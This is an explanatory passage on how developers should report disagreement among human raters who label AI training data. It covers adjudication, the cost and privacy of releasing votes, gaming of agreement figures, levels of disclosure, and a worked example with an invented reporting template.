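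The label can also depend on who settles raters' disagreements. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) compares medical experts with fact checkers as adjudicators of possible errors in medical text. The choice of adjudicator affected how accurate both human raters and an AI judge appeared to be. A reader who sees only the final labels can't tell how much the accuracy scores depend on that choice.

*Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) describes an intermediate position, "weak perspectivism", in which the developer gives some raters more weight than others but still produces one label. Weighting is useful when raters differ in competence, but readers need to know the weights and the reasons for them.

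The two sides disagree more about what to train on than about what to record. A developer can train a model on adjudicated labels and still keep the votes that raters cast before adjudication. The adjudicated labels provide the consistency that Röttger and colleagues want, and the votes let others check how many labels depended on the adjudicator.

### Objections to reporting

The most practical objection is that expert judgements can be expensive. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimate that coding and adjudicating the 72 rating tasks in their human-coded sample took about €6,300 of staff time, or nearly €90 per task. A developer can't always afford to have several experts judge every item.

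A developer can estimate how much raters typically disagree by collecting several ratings for only a random subset of comparisons. Suppose it has one rating for each of 100,000 comparisons. Collecting four more ratings for a random 1,000 of them, plus 1,000 repeat judgements to measure raters' self-consistency, would add 5,000 ratings, or 5%.

*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a test of AI advice, recommends that crowdsourced versions have more than one rater judge at least 20% of items. A fixed percentage is a poor guide, because precision depends mainly on the number of shared items and raters. For the 100,000 comparisons, 20% would require 20,000 extra ratings even with two raters per shared item. For a dataset of 300 items, 20% would give only 60 shared items, too few for a precise estimate.

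Privacy is a more serious concern when developers release individual votes, even if anonymous identifiers replace the raters' names. Suppose each of 50 raters judges a random 100 of 1,000 comparisons, with five raters per comparison. Someone who knows one comparison that a rater judged can narrow that rater down to five identifiers. Someone who knows three can single out the rater about 97% of the time and look up all of that person's other votes, which might reveal their views on politics or religion.

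A developer can reduce this risk by giving raters a new identifier for each batch, but readers then can't tell whether the same people are in the minority across batches. The developer could instead publish how often each rater was in the minority, without listing the items. It could also limit access to researchers who agree not to identify anyone. Díaz and colleagues ask developers whether they told raters how the data would be released, and whether raters can later withdraw from it. Fleisig and colleagues note that collecting more data from minority groups can unfairly burden those groups if they don't benefit from the resulting model.

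Publishing an agreement figure might also encourage developers to inflate it by dropping contested items, hiring people with similar views or letting raters discuss items before voting. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* set a target kappa of 0.70, which makes sense for raters who apply detailed written criteria. The same target would pressure raters of political neutrality to hide real differences.

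This is mainly an objection to publishing one number and treating a higher value as better. A developer can make the number harder to manipulate by choosing the sample and measure in advance, using votes cast before any discussion, and reporting how many items and raters it removed. It can also report accuracy on questions with known answers.

Companies may object that information about ratings is commercially sensitive. Prompts can contain users' private information, and guidelines can reveal how a company wants its next model to behave, but a table of vote splits contains no prompts, responses or guidelines. Coyne accepts that companies have a legitimate interest in how their models speak to users. That interest justifies letting a company choose a style, but not hiding how often raters agreed about it. Publishing the vote splits might embarrass a company or hint at how much it spends on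 ratings, but a company unwilling to publish them could let an independent auditor check them.

A bigger problem with the case for a single label is secrecy, because people can challenge a written standard only if they can read it. Röttger and colleagues note that the public saw 300 pages of Facebook's moderator guidelines in 2021 because of a whistleblower. If a company publishes neither its guidelines nor its raters' votes, outsiders have little basis for questioning its labels.

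The last objection is that readers may mistake noise for a conflict of values. In Aroyo and colleagues' study of chatbot safety, 19 people re-rated some conversations after four months. Eleven changed at least ten answers, and one changed 3,199. We can't calculate rates without knowing how many answers each person repeated, but the changes show that a vote isn't always a settled opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in their measure of inconsistency, so developers can't rely on a rater's background to identify noise.

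Developers can avoid this misunderstanding by publishing self-consistency next to agreement and not describing every split as a difference in values. Fleisig and colleagues also suggest including control items on which no reasonable person would disagree. Even if the whole spread were noise, readers would need to know about it, because labels from so few raters would be unreliable.

### Four levels of disclosure

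The objections apply to some forms of reporting much more than others. The table compares four.

| Published information | What a reader can learn | What remains unknown | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coefficient | Average agreement beyond chance | Whether disagreement affects most items or only some | Developers choose easy items or a flattering measure |
| Distribution of vote splits | How many items divided raters, and how evenly | Whether the same people were usually in the minority | Readers treat every split as a conflict of values |
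| Results by rater group | Whether groups differ on average | Disagreement within groups or along other lines | Small groups give unreliable results and may identify people |
| Individual votes with anonymous identifiers | Results under any voting rule, and who often dissents | Raters' backgrounds and reasons | Someone identifies a rater from a few known items |

Prabhakaran and colleagues describe a similar range of options, but their most detailed one adds raters' social backgrounds to the individual votes. This lets readers compare groups, but it also makes raters easier to identify.

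Results by group can mislead readers when the developer groups raters by only one characteristic. Aroyo and colleagues measured the average distance between two raters' sets of answers about safety, where a higher number means more disagreement. The distance was 0.060 between men and 0.037 between women, but most of this gap came from India, where the figures were 0.085 and 0.047. Among US raters they were almost equal, at 0.031 and 0.029. The figure was highest, at 0.123, among Indian men from one recruitment pool that contained only 12 Indian raters, men and women combined. A few people may therefore account for much of the apparent difference between men and women.

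Demographic groups may also be the wrong ones to compare. Fleisig and colleagues cite research in which people's social media use and their views on whether toxic content is a problem helped predict disagreement about hate speech, while gender and education did not. Developers should choose groups in advance for reasons connected to the task, and report how many people are in each.

Most developers should at least report the distribution of vote splits. This requires no extra data if they already have several votes per item. The distribution reveals almost nothing about individual raters and lets readers calculate an agreement rate. Public datasets should also include individual votes if raters have consented and the developer can manage the privacy risk. Results by group matter most when a developer claims that its raters represent a population.

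### A worked report

Suppose a developer draws 1,000 comparisons at random from its training data and gives each to five of its 50 raters. Every rater judges 100 comparisons. The order of the responses is random and raters can't choose a tie.

| Vote split | Comparisons | Rater pairs that agree | Contribution to overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 380 | 10 of 10 | 38.0 points |
| 4–1 | 340 | 6 of 10 | 20.4 points |
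| 3–2 | 280 | 4 of 10 | 11.2 points |
| All | 1,000 | – | 69.6% |

Two raters who judged the same comparison agree 69.6% of the time. Chance agreement is 50%, so the chance-corrected figure is 2 × 0.696 − 1, or about 0.39.

A very different dataset could have nearly the same figures. If 493 comparisons were unanimous and the other 507 split 3–2, agreement would be 0.493 + 0.507 × 0.4, which is also 69.6%, and the chance-corrected figure would again be about 0.39. But more than half of the comparisons would be close votes, compared with 28% in the first dataset.

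The second dataset also has 507 comparisons that split 3–2 but none that split 4–1, a suspicious pattern that neither coefficient reflects. If five raters vote independently and come from a large pool, we should expect at least half as many 4–1 splits as 3–2 splits, whatever the pool's preferences are. Even if everyone chose at random, 31% of comparisons would split 4–1 and 63% would split 3–2. The dataset should therefore have about 250 or more 4–1 splits.

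Perhaps the same five people judged everything, and three of them always prefer short answers while the other two always prefer detailed ones. They would agree whenever length didn't matter and split 3–2 whenever it did. The developer might then need a rule about length, or different models for different users. A reader who saw only the 0.39 would have no reason to suspect this pattern.

The vote splits also show how much filtering can change measured agreement. If the developer of the first dataset removed the 280 comparisons with close votes, agreement on the remaining 720 would be 81% and the chance-corrected figure would rise from 0.39 to 0.62, even though no rater had become more careful or changed their mind.

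The template below adds the context a reader needs to interpret the votes. It is this reference's own synthesis of the recommendations and problems discussed so far, not an established standard. The entries are invented.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Role of raters | Evidence about what users prefer |
| Question | "Which response would you rather receive?" Random order, no ties |
| Sample | 1,000 comparisons, drawn at random from 100,000 before any filtering |
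| Raters | 50 people, drawn at random from users who agreed to take part; five per comparison, 100 comparisons each |
| Vote splits | 380 split 5–0, 340 split 4–1, 280 split 3–2 |
| Agreement | 69.6% of rater pairs; chance-corrected 0.39, with a 95% interval of 0.34 to 0.44 after resampling both comparisons and raters |
| Self-consistency | 82% on 1,000 judgements that raters repeated a week later |
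| Minority votes | 18% of votes on average; between 11% and 26% for the middle 40 raters |
| Pay | $24 an hour, including training and waiting time; no bonus or penalty linked to agreement |
| Calibration | One hour of practice with the interface; no discussion of these items; no screening by agreement |
| Source of outputs | 500 pairs from the current model: 140, 170 and 190 in the three splits, 63.6% agreement. 500 pairs of one current and one older output: 240, 170 and 90, 75.6% agreement |
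| AI assistance | Raters saw no AI suggestions |
| Exclusions | The developer removed no comparisons or raters after collecting the votes |
| Training label | Vote share for these 1,000 comparisons; a single vote for the other 99,000 |
| Access | Vote splits are public; approved researchers can see individual votes; raters gave consent and may withdraw |

The pay and calibration fields help a reader rule out some explanations for the agreement rate. These raters couldn't earn more by guessing what others would choose, and the developer didn't select them for having similar views.

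The raters repeated 82% of their own choices but matched each other only 69.6% of the time. Unless many remembered their earlier answers, this suggests that some of the remaining disagreement came from lasting differences in taste or in how raters understood the question.

The source of the outputs matters when someone compares this report with a later one. If the next sample contained only pairs from the same model, agreement could fall from 69.6% to 63.6% without any change in the raters.

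A developer should adapt the template to the role of its raters. For a factual task, it should add the raters' accuracy on questions with known answers and say who settled disputed items. If raters are extending the developer's own judgement, it should publish the guidelines and how often the raters' answers matched its own. If they have authority over the model's behaviour, it should also report the voting rule and every type of decision it reserved for itself.
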